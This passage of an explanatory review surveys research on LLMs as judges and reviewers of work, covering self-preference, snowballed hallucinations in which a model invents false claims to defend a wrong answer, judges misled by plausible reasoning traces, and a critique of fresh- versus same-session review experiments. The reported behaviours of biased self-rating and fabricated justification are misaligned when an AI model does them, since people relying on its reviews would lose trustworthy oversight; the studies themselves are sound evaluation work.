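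Two other tests found little favouritism. In *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents graded 25 pieces of Python code, each attributed at random to Claude, OpenAI's Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent clearly favoured code attributed to its own company. *Section 4b*, an independent summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. The ratings by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 moved by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

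Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did find an effect from labelling a selection as the model's own or another's. To avoid a recognisable writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, each about a character, event, setting or style. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Each selection was labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", whether or not that was true.

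Selections labeled "own" scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labeled "other", and the true source made no significant difference. Chae and colleagues also compared each judge's ratings with the ones it had given without a label. Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted about 0.28, so most of the gap came from lower ratings for selections labeled "other". But the judges differed. GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for "other" selections, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings for "own" selections.

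They repeated the labelling with research proposals, which were scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

These results conflict less with those of Khullar and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. The 0.43-point effect on a scale from 1 to 7 is equivalent to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The shift for research proposals would be 0.2 points on that scale, which would be hard to detect among averages that lie within half a point of one another. The larger effect also came from a task with no right answer, where a label can influence the score more easily. Users can easily leave the author's identity out of the request.

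### Favouring its own style in any conversation

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, in which a model favours its own text over text by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) described self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, and most later studies start from their account. They also defined self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. A model can prefer its own text without recognising it. They use "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and judged the text, not that the model has any idea of itself.

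*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* used summaries of news articles in its experiments. According to a forum summary of the paper, GPT-4 was clearly better at recognising its own summaries than the two weaker models were at recognising theirs. All three models showed the strongest preference for their own summaries when the alternative was written by a human.

A new conversation doesn't change the wording of a text, so it would not remove a model's preference for its own style. In Khullar and colleagues' coding test, though, models rating patches in a new context were hardly more lenient towards their own than towards other models' patches. They became more lenient only when the patch appeared in their own turn.

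A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. If a model picks its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons, and that answer is better in 70, the total gives no sign of bias. Later studies therefore compare the model's verdicts with an independent standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the judgments of three other models and finds that response style and the data used in a judge's later training both influence self-preference.

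An independent standard doesn't settle the matter, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it. It may pick its own wrong answer over a better one simply because it can't tell them apart. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how often the judge picked that one:

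self-preference = share of votes for its own wrong answer − share of votes for another model's wrong answer

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of the vote when comparing them with better answers, and gave other models' wrong answers about 43%. Only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points.

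Across four earlier experimental designs, this comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference the original method would have reported, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of news articles from the 2024 study, GPT-4 was about 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this reversal depends on GPT-5's judgments. More of the bias tended to remain in larger models than in small ones, and it remained most consistently in the Qwen models.

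The results for story selections were similar. Without labels, seven of Chae and colleagues' ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Across all ten, the average advantage was still 0.18 points after the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. The advantage was practically zero when they also excluded two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores.

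Some studies from 2026 still find self-preference after similar precautions:

- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human ratings and with six unrelated models, and finds that most judges favour text by their own model or a related one.
- *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports that every vision-language model it tested favoured its own conversations, even after adjustments for ability and leniency. The average was 2.6 points, but the smallest model gave itself 12.9.
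- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of eight models ranked its own medical conversations higher than outside judges ranked them. The length of the conversation made no consistent difference.

The medical study also shows why counting how often a model prefers its own work can mislead. Claude Opus preferred its own conversation in 51.6% of comparisons at first, rising to 88.4% as its conversations improved, yet it scored its own work more harshly than outside judges did.

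The early studies almost certainly overstated self-preference, but models probably still show it, to a degree that depends heavily on the model and the task. It matters most when a reviewer has to choose between its own version of a function and someone else's. Starting a new conversation doesn't prevent self-preference in that case, because each version's text is the same in any context.

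## Does seeing the original reasoning help or mislead a reviewer?

Khullar and colleagues removed the reasoning traces when they compared ratings in old and new conversations, so their results don't show how a trace affects a reviewer. Other experiments show a reviewer the same answer with and without its reasoning. Plausible reasoning usually makes models more likely to accept an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Some strong models instead become stricter and reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

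### False claims in defence of a wrong answer

GPT-4 told researchers that 9677 is not a prime number because 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, call this a snowballed hallucination, which is a false claim that a model makes in support of an earlier mistake but can recognise as false when asked about it alone.

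They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, one for each topic: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. They chose the questions so that a wrong answer would need a false claim to support it, such as a flight that doesn't exist. They then asked the same model about that claim in a new session.

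| Model | Questions | Wrong answers | False claims recognised in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% |
| ChatGPT | Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT | Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | Flights | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4 | Primes | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 | Senators | 87.0% | 74.3% |

On average, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Both models began more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No", before any working, although these questions take several steps to solve. That first word stayed in the context, and the models then wrote an explanation that fitted it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same effect: earlier wrong text strengthens the model's association with the wrong outcome.

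Telling GPT-4 to think step by step cut its error rate from 83.4% to 3.9%. In 55 of the 58 wrong answers that remained, GPT-4 could still recognise its claim as false.

Zhang and colleagues never asked the check question in the original conversation, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of no longer seeing the wrong answer from the benefit of getting an easier question. A question like "Is 13 a factor of 9677?" points directly to the false claim, as the repeated claims did in Chen and colleagues' audits. For the prime numbers, the correct answer to every check question was also "No", so a model that tended to say no would have seemed to know the answers.

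### Check questions with the draft out of view

Chain-of-Verification, the method of check questions that Chen and colleagues also tried, has been tested both with and without the draft in view, which is the missing comparison. In the method's original form, the model drafts an answer, answers questions that check it, and then revises the draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested several versions with Llama 65B. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one pass, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answered them in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gave each question its own prompt.

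| Task | Measure | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier lists (politicians born in Boston) | Precision | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Harder lists (orchids native to Vietnam) | Precision | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Questions with several short answers | F1 | 39% | 46% | – | 48% |
| Biographies | Score from an automatic fact-checker | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 |

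Hiding the draft helped on every task. But on the easier lists, checking with the draft in view accounted for 12 of the 19 points gained. The two list tasks had only 56 and 55 questions, so the small differences between the two-step and factored versions probably mean little.

The two-step method improved precision but also produced fewer correct answers. On an easier list, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right ones fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the second drop relatively small, though it is more than a third.

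They also found that only about 17% of the names in the first lists were right, while the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. The check questions may be easier because they go from a person to a place ("Where was this politician born?"), while the list questions go from a place to people ("Who are some politicians born in Boston?").

The largest single gain on the biographies, from 63.7 to 71.4, came from an extra step in which the model saw the draft again, compared its answers with it, and marked the inconsistencies. Seeing the draft may therefore do little harm once a reviewer has worked out its own answer. Stating the claim in the question did seem to do some harm, since precision on the harder lists was 19% with yes/no questions that contained the claim and 22% with open questions.

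The method can still confirm a wrong answer if the model has the fact wrong, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out.

### Judges that see the whole trace

In newer experiments, models judge a whole answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave ten models a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning trace that led to it. The models had to reply without reasoning first, saying "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" if not.

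The next table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, of which Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. The paper reports each kind of mistake as a share of all 500 answers. The table instead gives mistakes about wrong answers as a share of the wrong answers, and mistakes about right answers as a share of the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers not accepted, answer alone | Right answers not accepted, with reasoning |
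|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Qwen3-8B judged its own answers in a new context, so its row is the closest to fresh-context review. When it could see the reasoning trace, it accepted most of its wrong answers as correct.

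Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence. Claude's verdicts matched the answer key 84% of the time when it saw the reasoning and 76% when it didn't. With the reasoning, it accepted 81 fewer wrong answers but also 40 fewer right ones. Its accuracy improved only because three quarters of the answers were wrong. If half had been right, seeing the reasoning would have raised Claude's share of mistaken verdicts from 19% to 26%, assuming it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates.

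When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, strong judges accepted far more wrong ones if they saw its reasoning. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answers and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1, judging its own work in a new context, went from 18% to 94%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

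These figures show how little an approval can be worth. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

P(approve | right) / P(approve | wrong)

When DeepSeek-V3.1 judged its own answers without the reasoning trace, it accepted 78% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 4.4. With the trace, it accepted 98% of right answers and 94% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.05. Overall, 46% of the answers were right, compared with 79% of those it approved without the trace and 48% of those it approved with it. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) derives a general limit from the same ratio. If a reviewer accepts at least a share 1 − ε of wrong answers, its approval provides at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − ε)) bits of evidence that an answer is right. For a reviewer that accepts 99% of wrong answers, the limit is about 0.014 bits.

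On grade-school maths, seeing the reasoning behind DeepSeek-V3.1's solutions raised GPT-4o's agreement with the answer key from 66% to 95%, but it also led GPT-4o to accept 16 of the 22 wrong solutions, up from 5. Nearly 96% of all the solutions were right, so a judge that approved everything would have scored slightly higher than GPT-4o did. On a set of 140 harder maths answers, half of them wrong, five of six judges became less accurate when they saw the reasoning. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 53% to 64%.

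Another test separates the effect of the reasoning trace from that of the rest of the conversation. Three Qwen3 models answered factual questions and then judged each answer in the same turn. They also judged answers in a new context, with and without the trace.

| Model | Own answers accepted in the same turn | In a new context, with the trace | In a new context, without the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
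| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

For the two smaller models, using a new context made no difference if it included the reasoning trace, so the trace seems to account for their extra leniency. The largest model was most lenient without the trace. Qwen3-8B's verdicts were about 63% accurate in all three conditions, so its stricter reviews were no more accurate.

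### A lower bar for every answer

A judge can change its verdicts because it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better, or because it accepts answers more or less readily. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes for 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 96 wrong and 84 right answers, and the researchers varied only the explanation that came with each.

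| What the judge saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer and a plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Answer and the reasoning that produced it | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Answer and a deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Cai and colleagues describe the change with two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make yes/no decisions. Let CRR be the share of wrong answers rejected and IRR the share of right answers rejected. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then:

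- discriminability: *d*′ = *z*(CRR) − *z*(IRR)
- decision criterion: *c* = ½[*z*(CRR) + *z*(IRR)]

A higher *d*′ means the judge is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily. For the average rates with the answer alone, *d*′ = −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54 and *c* = −0.46. With a plain justification, *d*′ is 0.61 and *c* is −0.84, so the judges accepted answers much more readily, but their ability to tell correct from wrong barely changed. The same holds when Cai and colleagues calculate both quantities for each judge and then average them.

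Applying these formulas to the factual questions in the previous experiment makes the strong judges look less impressive. Claude Sonnet 4.5's *d*′ was 1.9 with the answer alone and 1.6 with the reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was 1.5 and 1.4. These drops could be due to chance, but neither judge showed any sign of separating right from wrong answers better when it saw the reasoning. The reasoning had mostly made them stricter about accepting answers, while it had made Qwen3-8B more lenient.

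GPT-5.4 mini was also one of the 14 judges, so it reviewed its own answers without being told they were its own. It rejected 17 of its 96 wrong answers when it saw only the answers and 13 when it also saw the reasoning. The first number was already so low that seeing the reasoning could hardly have reduced it much.

Two judges didn't follow the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when it saw an explanation, though on a separate set of questions it too became more lenient. Persuasive explanations misled judges even on easy questions, which they could usually answer themselves. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly, but the explanations cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling ten of the judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by a quarter, and having them answer the question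 first raised it by 13%, with large differences between judges.

People seem to respond to explanations similarly. In the user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

### One trace that hides an error and one that exposes it

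Tu and colleagues give an example of reasoning that misled reviewers. When they asked Qwen3-8B who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is, it answered Amanda Kessel. The correct answer, according to the answer key, is Lisa Stelly. A judge that sees only Kessel's name has little reason to connect her with the video, but the reasoning trace describes her as a fan who took part in the shoot and as the girlfriend of a friend of the band. The trace also puts the song on the wrong album near the start, but the rest is coherent, and weaker judges accepted the answer after reading it.

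The other question was when Toyota first came to the United States. Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but the answer key gives 1957. 1958 looks reasonable by itself. However, the trace includes a remark that some sources may give 1957 for the first import, before returning to 1958 as the "commonly accepted answer". A reviewer who reads this knows which fact to check. Stronger judges noticed the problem and rejected the answer.

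Visible steps help most when a reviewer can test each one without outside knowledge. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study of how to train verifiers, assumes that a reviewer can check every step using the problem and the steps before it. The checker in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) similarly splits a maths solution into steps and checks whether each one follows. In the seating problem from Tsui's benchmark, such a reviewer could reject the line 5!/2 = 60 without solving the rest. But a reviewer would need outside knowledge to check a claim about who appeared in a music video.

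The judges in the experiments by Tu and colleagues had to give a verdict at once, without working through the steps. The results therefore apply to a reviewer that only reads a trace, and one that checks it line by line might do better. Even then, a faulty step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, so a judge that rejects an answer because of one bad line will sometimes reject a correct one. This may partly explain why Claude rejected so many.

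### Anchoring and long contexts

Song offers two explanations for why seeing the old conversation might make a review worse. One is anchoring, where early information carries too much weight in later judgments. Song cites Lou and Sun (2025) as evidence of this in language models. The other is the length of the context. Song cites Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that models use the middle of a long context less than its beginning and end, and Hong and colleagues (2025), who tested 18 models and saw performance fall as inputs got longer.

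The two explanations predict different mistakes. Anchoring would bias a reviewer towards the draft's conclusion even in a short context, while difficulty with length would make it miss things whatever the draft concluded. Removing a wrong draft from a 500-token context would therefore help an anchored reviewer but make little difference to one that struggles with length. Removing 40,000 tokens of old program output would help that second reviewer more.

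Chain-of-Verification comes close to measuring anchoring. Precision on the easier lists rose from 29% to 36% when the model answered its verification questions without seeing the draft. The contexts were short, so length can't easily explain the gain. A control in the image experiment is also evidence against length as the explanation. When Cai and colleagues added generic text that gave no support to the answer, *c* rose by 0.08, a slight move towards rejection, while text that supported the answer lowered *c* by about 0.4.

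Extra text can also change a verdict by making the reasoning look bad. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, on topics such as the Earth's orbit, at the start of each reasoning trace. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although 44.8% of the answers were right. Four sentences add little length, so GPT-4o seems to have taken the digression itself as a sign of a wrong answer. Its acceptance rate changed much less when the sentences came at the end.

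These experiments support anchoring more strongly than length, but none of them resembles a working session of 50,000 tokens, where both could matter. Brilliant argues that mistakes build up as reasoning gets longer and that a reviewer in the same context inherits them, so a fresh context should help most after a long session. That is plausible, but his argument is theoretical and he presents no new measurements.

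### What the reviewer no longer knows

Suppose a user asks a model for a script that sends orders to an old warehouse system. They discover that the system loses orders when several arrive at once, and the user mentions that it needs a full second between orders. The model writes a loop that sends one order at a time and waits half a second after each.

A fresh reviewer who sees only the script may well report the loop as slow and suggest sending the orders in parallel, which would bring back a problem the user had already solved. The reviewer also can't notice the real error, because nothing in the script shows that the wait should be twice as long. Both mistakes come from not seeing the conversation, and a more capable model would be almost as likely to make them.

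There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. In each piece of work, Song planted one error that concerned whether the work would function in its intended setting. Reviewers with the full history found 18% of these errors, and reviewers with only the finished work found 13%, a difference Song didn't test for significance. A third group saw the work and the original request, which should have helped if missing context were the main difficulty, but this group found only 9%.

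Giving the reviewer the whole trace would restore the missing facts, but it would also expose the reviewer to the model's arguments for its own answer. An outdated trace could also make sound work look wrong. When Cai and colleagues attached reasoning from an unrelated question, the share of correct answers that the judges rejected rose by 30.7 percentage points. A trace from before the last round of edits would match the work better than that, but it could still mislead the reviewer in the same way.

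The user in the warehouse example could instead tell the reviewer that the system needs one second between orders and that sending orders in parallel has already failed, but leave out the model's explanation of why half a second is enough. The reviewer would then have the facts it needs to notice that the wait is too short. None of these experiments tested giving the reviewer the facts without the explanation, but this approach avoids the kind of text that made judges more lenient.

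## Does a review in a fresh session find more errors?

Song had one model review the same work in the session that produced it and in a new session, which is the choice a user faces. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported an F1 of 28.6% for fresh-context review and 24.6% for same-session review. Song later excluded a set of same-session reviews of uncertain origin, which raised the second figure to 27.1%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. In the corrected results, the fresh-context reviews found 27.1% of the errors and the same-session reviews found 28.3%. The fresh-context reviews had a slightly higher F1 only because they raised fewer false alarms.

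*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using errors that models had made themselves. A new session helped one model very much and another not at all.

### Thirty pieces of work and 150 errors

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the same model then put five errors into each of the 30 pieces: one factual error, one internal contradiction, one problem that would arise only in the intended setting, one point that readers could misinterpret, and one omission. In a tutorial on login tokens, for example, the altered code signs two kinds of token with the same secret key. An altered presentation credits OpenAI with creating the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools.

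| Condition | What the reviewer should have seen |
|---|---|
| Same-session review | the conversation that produced the work, and the work |
| Repeated same-session review | all of that, plus a first review |
| Fresh review with the request | the user's original request and the work |
| Fresh review of the work alone | only the work |

Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed all 30 pieces three times in each condition, for a total of 360 reviews. The instructions told it to make five checks, which correspond closely to the five types of error, and to list each finding with its location, description, type and severity. A reviewer told only to "check this" might do worse without those five checks.

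A program decided whether a finding matched one of the five errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song gives the exact rule. A finding earns:

- 3 points if it names the same line as the error, or 1 point if it names a line within five of it
- up to 4 points for keywords, in proportion to how many of the words in the error's record also appear in the finding
- 1 point if it gives the same type of error

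A finding counts as a match if it earns at least 2 points. Suppose the Saturday flaw in the business-day calculator is on line 14. A reviewer who names line 14 and calls the flaw a factual error earns 4 points, before any points for keywords. A reviewer who only complains about a variable name on line 14 earns 3 points, so the program counts the flaw as found. A reviewer who describes the flaw correctly but gives its location as "in the weekend check" earns 1 point for the type, and the finding counts only if it also includes a quarter of the keywords. Song did not check the matches by hand.

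### One excluded run

The run-by-run scores explain why the result changed.

| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average, first version | Average, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (later excluded) | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Repeated same-session review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh review with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
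| Fresh review of the work alone | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* gave a p-value of 0.008 for the difference between 28.6% and 24.6%, which are averages over three runs, but the p-value came from run 1 alone, where the difference was 11.5 points instead of four. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of review were equally good. The first version also claimed that fresh review of the work alone came first in every run, but it did so only in run 1.

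Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the descriptions in the third same-session run also appeared, word for word, in the script that wrote the result files. The session that managed the experiment may have pasted the findings into the script to save them, but Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output and left the run out. Separate scripts for that run also worded the review request differently.

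The excluded run had the lowest score in the same-session condition, so leaving it out raised that condition's average. A test that averages the scores for each piece of work over its runs gives p = 0.021 with the run included and p = 0.26 without it. Neither value is corrected for the number of comparisons, and 0.021 is not significant after correction for the nine comparisons in the later study. Song settled the exclusion rules before recomputing the full results, and the exclusion weakened Song's own published claim, so there is little reason to suspect that Song excluded the run to get a favorable result.

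The comparison depends just as much on the fresh reviewers' first run. Without it, they would average 24.4% and the same-session reviewers would be almost three points ahead. Nothing in the records justifies dropping that run, but its score is strange. The fresh reviewers matched 56 of the 150 errors in run 1, 37 in run 2 and 29 in run 3, with the same model, the same work and supposedly the same instructions. If each error had an independent 27% chance of a match, the highest and lowest of three runs would typically differ by about nine errors, not 27. Errors within one review aren't fully independent, so the expected gap is somewhat wider, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

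In the second version, only the advantage over repeated same-session review, 28.6% against 21.7%, remained significant (p = 0.004). The later study, which corrects for more comparisons, reports p = 0.011. Most of this advantage comes from run 1, where the difference was 18.5 points. The difference was 2.5 points in run 2, and in run 3 the repeated review was ahead by 0.2 points.

The first version reported the largest benefit for critical errors. The fresh reviewers found 40% of them, and the same-session reviewers found 29%. That comparison still includes the excluded run and is based on only 30 different critical errors.

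Fresh and same-session reviews also tended to find the same errors. Song measures the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one of them found. The overlap averaged 59.9% between a fresh review and a same-session review, and 52.2% between two fresh reviews. If the old conversation had kept the model from noticing a particular set of errors, one would expect a fresh review to overlap less with a same-session review than with another fresh one.

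### What the same-session reviewers received

All 360 reviews ran through the agent tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding with Claude. The tool starts each review as a separate process with an empty context. That suits fresh-context review, but for same-session review, someone has to supply the session's history.

Song's main script was written to put the review request after the conversation that produced the work, but nobody recorded the prompts the reviewers actually received, so it is unclear whether the same-session reviewers saw that conversation. If they didn't, the two conditions were almost identical, and one would expect a small difference between them.

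Even with the specified history, the condition would differ from in-context self-review in an ordinary chat because the request included another copy of the work. The errors therefore appeared in a user's message in both conditions, so the experiment couldn't measure the self-correction blind spot.

The errors also came from separate sessions, so the history presumably contained no reasoning that had led to them. It may even have contained the original work without the errors, in which case a reviewer could have found them by comparing the two copies. Claude wrote each piece in response to a fixed prompt, so the history was probably much shorter than in a typical production session. A new session seems most likely to help after a long conversation whose reasoning led to the mistake, which this experiment hardly tests.

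Comparing same-session review with fresh review that includes the original request better isolates the effect of removing the conversation. The fresh reviewers did worse in this comparison, with an F1 of 23.8% versus 27.1% for same-session review. The data are noisy enough that this difference may mean nothing, but it doesn't support the idea that removing the conversation helps.

In the first version of the paper, Song argued that even seeing the request anchors a reviewer, because fresh reviewers scored 4.8 points higher without it. This difference is not significant either after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.23). Song also withheld the request from three models from other companies, and the changes in their F1 ranged from −0.2 to +3.0 points, which is weak evidence that the request anchors reviewers.

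### Language, matching and missed errors

According to the first version, the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh reviewers in English, which may have helped the fresh reviewers because models reason better in English. But the audit found that in run 1, only 20 of the 30 reviews of the work alone were in English, and reviews in the other conditions, including fresh review with the request, were mostly in Korean.

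The effect of English on the scores is hard to predict. It might have helped the reviewers think, but they probably also lost points because the program checked for keywords from Korean descriptions. A reviewer who explained the Saturday flaw in English without naming the line might get no credit for it. The fresh reviewers may therefore have done better in run 1 than their high score suggests.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) used a Korean prompt and improved the matching program so that it ignored Korean grammatical endings. A single fresh review of the same 30 pieces then scored 37.6%, up from 28.6%. Song attributes the rise to the new program and reports that it gives comparable values for the original reviews. But the reviewers also reported 9.3 findings per piece, up from 4.5, and the matching program can't affect that number. Whatever its cause, the rise within this one condition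 was nine points, compared with the disputed difference of 1.5 points between conditions.

The managing session copied all the reviews in the four conditions into structured files, and no raw model output survives, which adds to the uncertainty. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song describes the remaining records as unverified. Settling the matter would require running the reviews again.

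Every condition in the original experiment missed most of the errors. Fresh-session reviewers given only the work found 48% of the factual errors and 37% of the contradictions, but only 13% to 19% of each of the other three types. They missed 60% of the critical errors. These rates come from one model checking work in one language, mostly on technical subjects. If such a reviewer reports few errors, in either kind of session, that is poor evidence that the work is sound.

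### A second review

In the original experiment, the repeated same-session review produced more findings than a single one, but a smaller share of them were real (21.0% precision, compared with 26.2%). Song included this condition to check whether fresh reviewers do better just because they provide a second look. It doesn't serve that purpose well, since the fresh reviewers looked only once. Song also told the model in the second request that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned, which is close to asking for more findings.

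*More Rounds, More Noise* tested repeated review in fresh sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece, and then a second reviewer checked it in a fresh session. In one procedure, the second reviewer received only the work. In two others, the first reviewer also wrote questions for the author, and a new session, given only the work and the questions, answered them as the author. The second reviewer then received the work with either the questions alone or both the questions and the answers.

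The next table gives averages per piece, each of which contained five planted errors. For the two-round procedures, the totals include both rounds.

| Procedure | Findings | Planted errors found | False alarms | Repeated reports of a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Second review with questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
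| Second review with questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |
| Second review of the work alone | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |

With questions and answers, the second round raised recall from 52.9% to 60.7%, but false alarms rose by 62% and F1 fell by 7.3 points (p < 0.001). A single review had the best F1 on 25 of the 30 pieces. Adding the answers to the questions made no significant difference. A three-round version did even worse in a pilot with ten pieces, so Song dropped it.

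It is easy to work out when another round raises F1. Let *T* be the number of planted errors found, *N* the number of findings and *E* the number of planted errors. Precision is *T*/*N* and recall is *T*/*E*, so

F1 = 2*T* / (*N* + *E*)

If a second round adds *n* findings, of which *t* are newly found errors, F1 rises only if

*t* / *n* > *T* / (*N* + *E*)

The right-hand side is half the current F1. For a single fresh review, it is 2.64/(9.3 + 5), or about 18%. With questions and answers, the second round added about 5.9 findings per piece, of which 0.37 (6%) were newly found errors, far below the threshold.

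But the scoring exaggerates the loss because it counts a repeated report of a planted error against precision, even though two reviewers who find the same error independently give a user more reason to believe it. If a user removed the repeats, F1 calculated from the averages would be about 41% for one review, 37% for two reviews with questions and answers, and 35% for two independent reviews. The second round would still lower F1, but by about four points instead of seven with questions and answers, and by about six instead of eleven with independent reviews.

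Song attributes the extra false alarms to what the paper calls false positive pressure, meaning that by the second round the reviewer has few real errors left to find but still has to report something. This doesn't quite fit the results, since reviewers had found only about 2.7 of the five errors after the first round, leaving nearly half. They may instead have run out of errors that this model can easily detect.

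Such pressure also can't explain the false alarms of a second reviewer who saw only the work, because that reviewer didn't know there had been a first round. The second reviewer added 4.47 false alarms per piece, slightly fewer than the 5.23 that a single fresh review produces. Combining the findings of two ordinary reviews is enough to account for the increase. Song also ran this procedure only once per piece, but ran the others three times.

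The questions and answers caused another problem in the pilot. Song's prompt also asked the second reviewer to verify the author's answers, and reviewers began to criticise the conversation instead of the work. In one case, three of the four new findings concerned the answers. Song calls this review target drift. A revised prompt told reviewers to use the answers only for reference, but false alarms fell only slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. Similar drift could affect any reviewer who gets a long discussion along with the work.

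How a user combines several reviews also matters. When Song kept only findings that appeared in at least two of three independent fresh reviews, F1 was 39.3%. That is much better than pooling all findings from two reviews, because the vote discards false alarms that only one reviewer raises. But it is only 1.7 points better than a single review and requires three reviews instead of one. Song tested the result against the two-round procedure but reports no test against the single review.

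F1 may also be the wrong measure for some users. With questions and answers, a second round produces almost nine false alarms for each additional real error it finds. That would be too many for someone checking slides, but perhaps acceptable for someone checking a payment system. The follow-up had no same-session condition, so it can't show whether a second review in the original conversation would have been better or worse.

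### Errors that models made themselves

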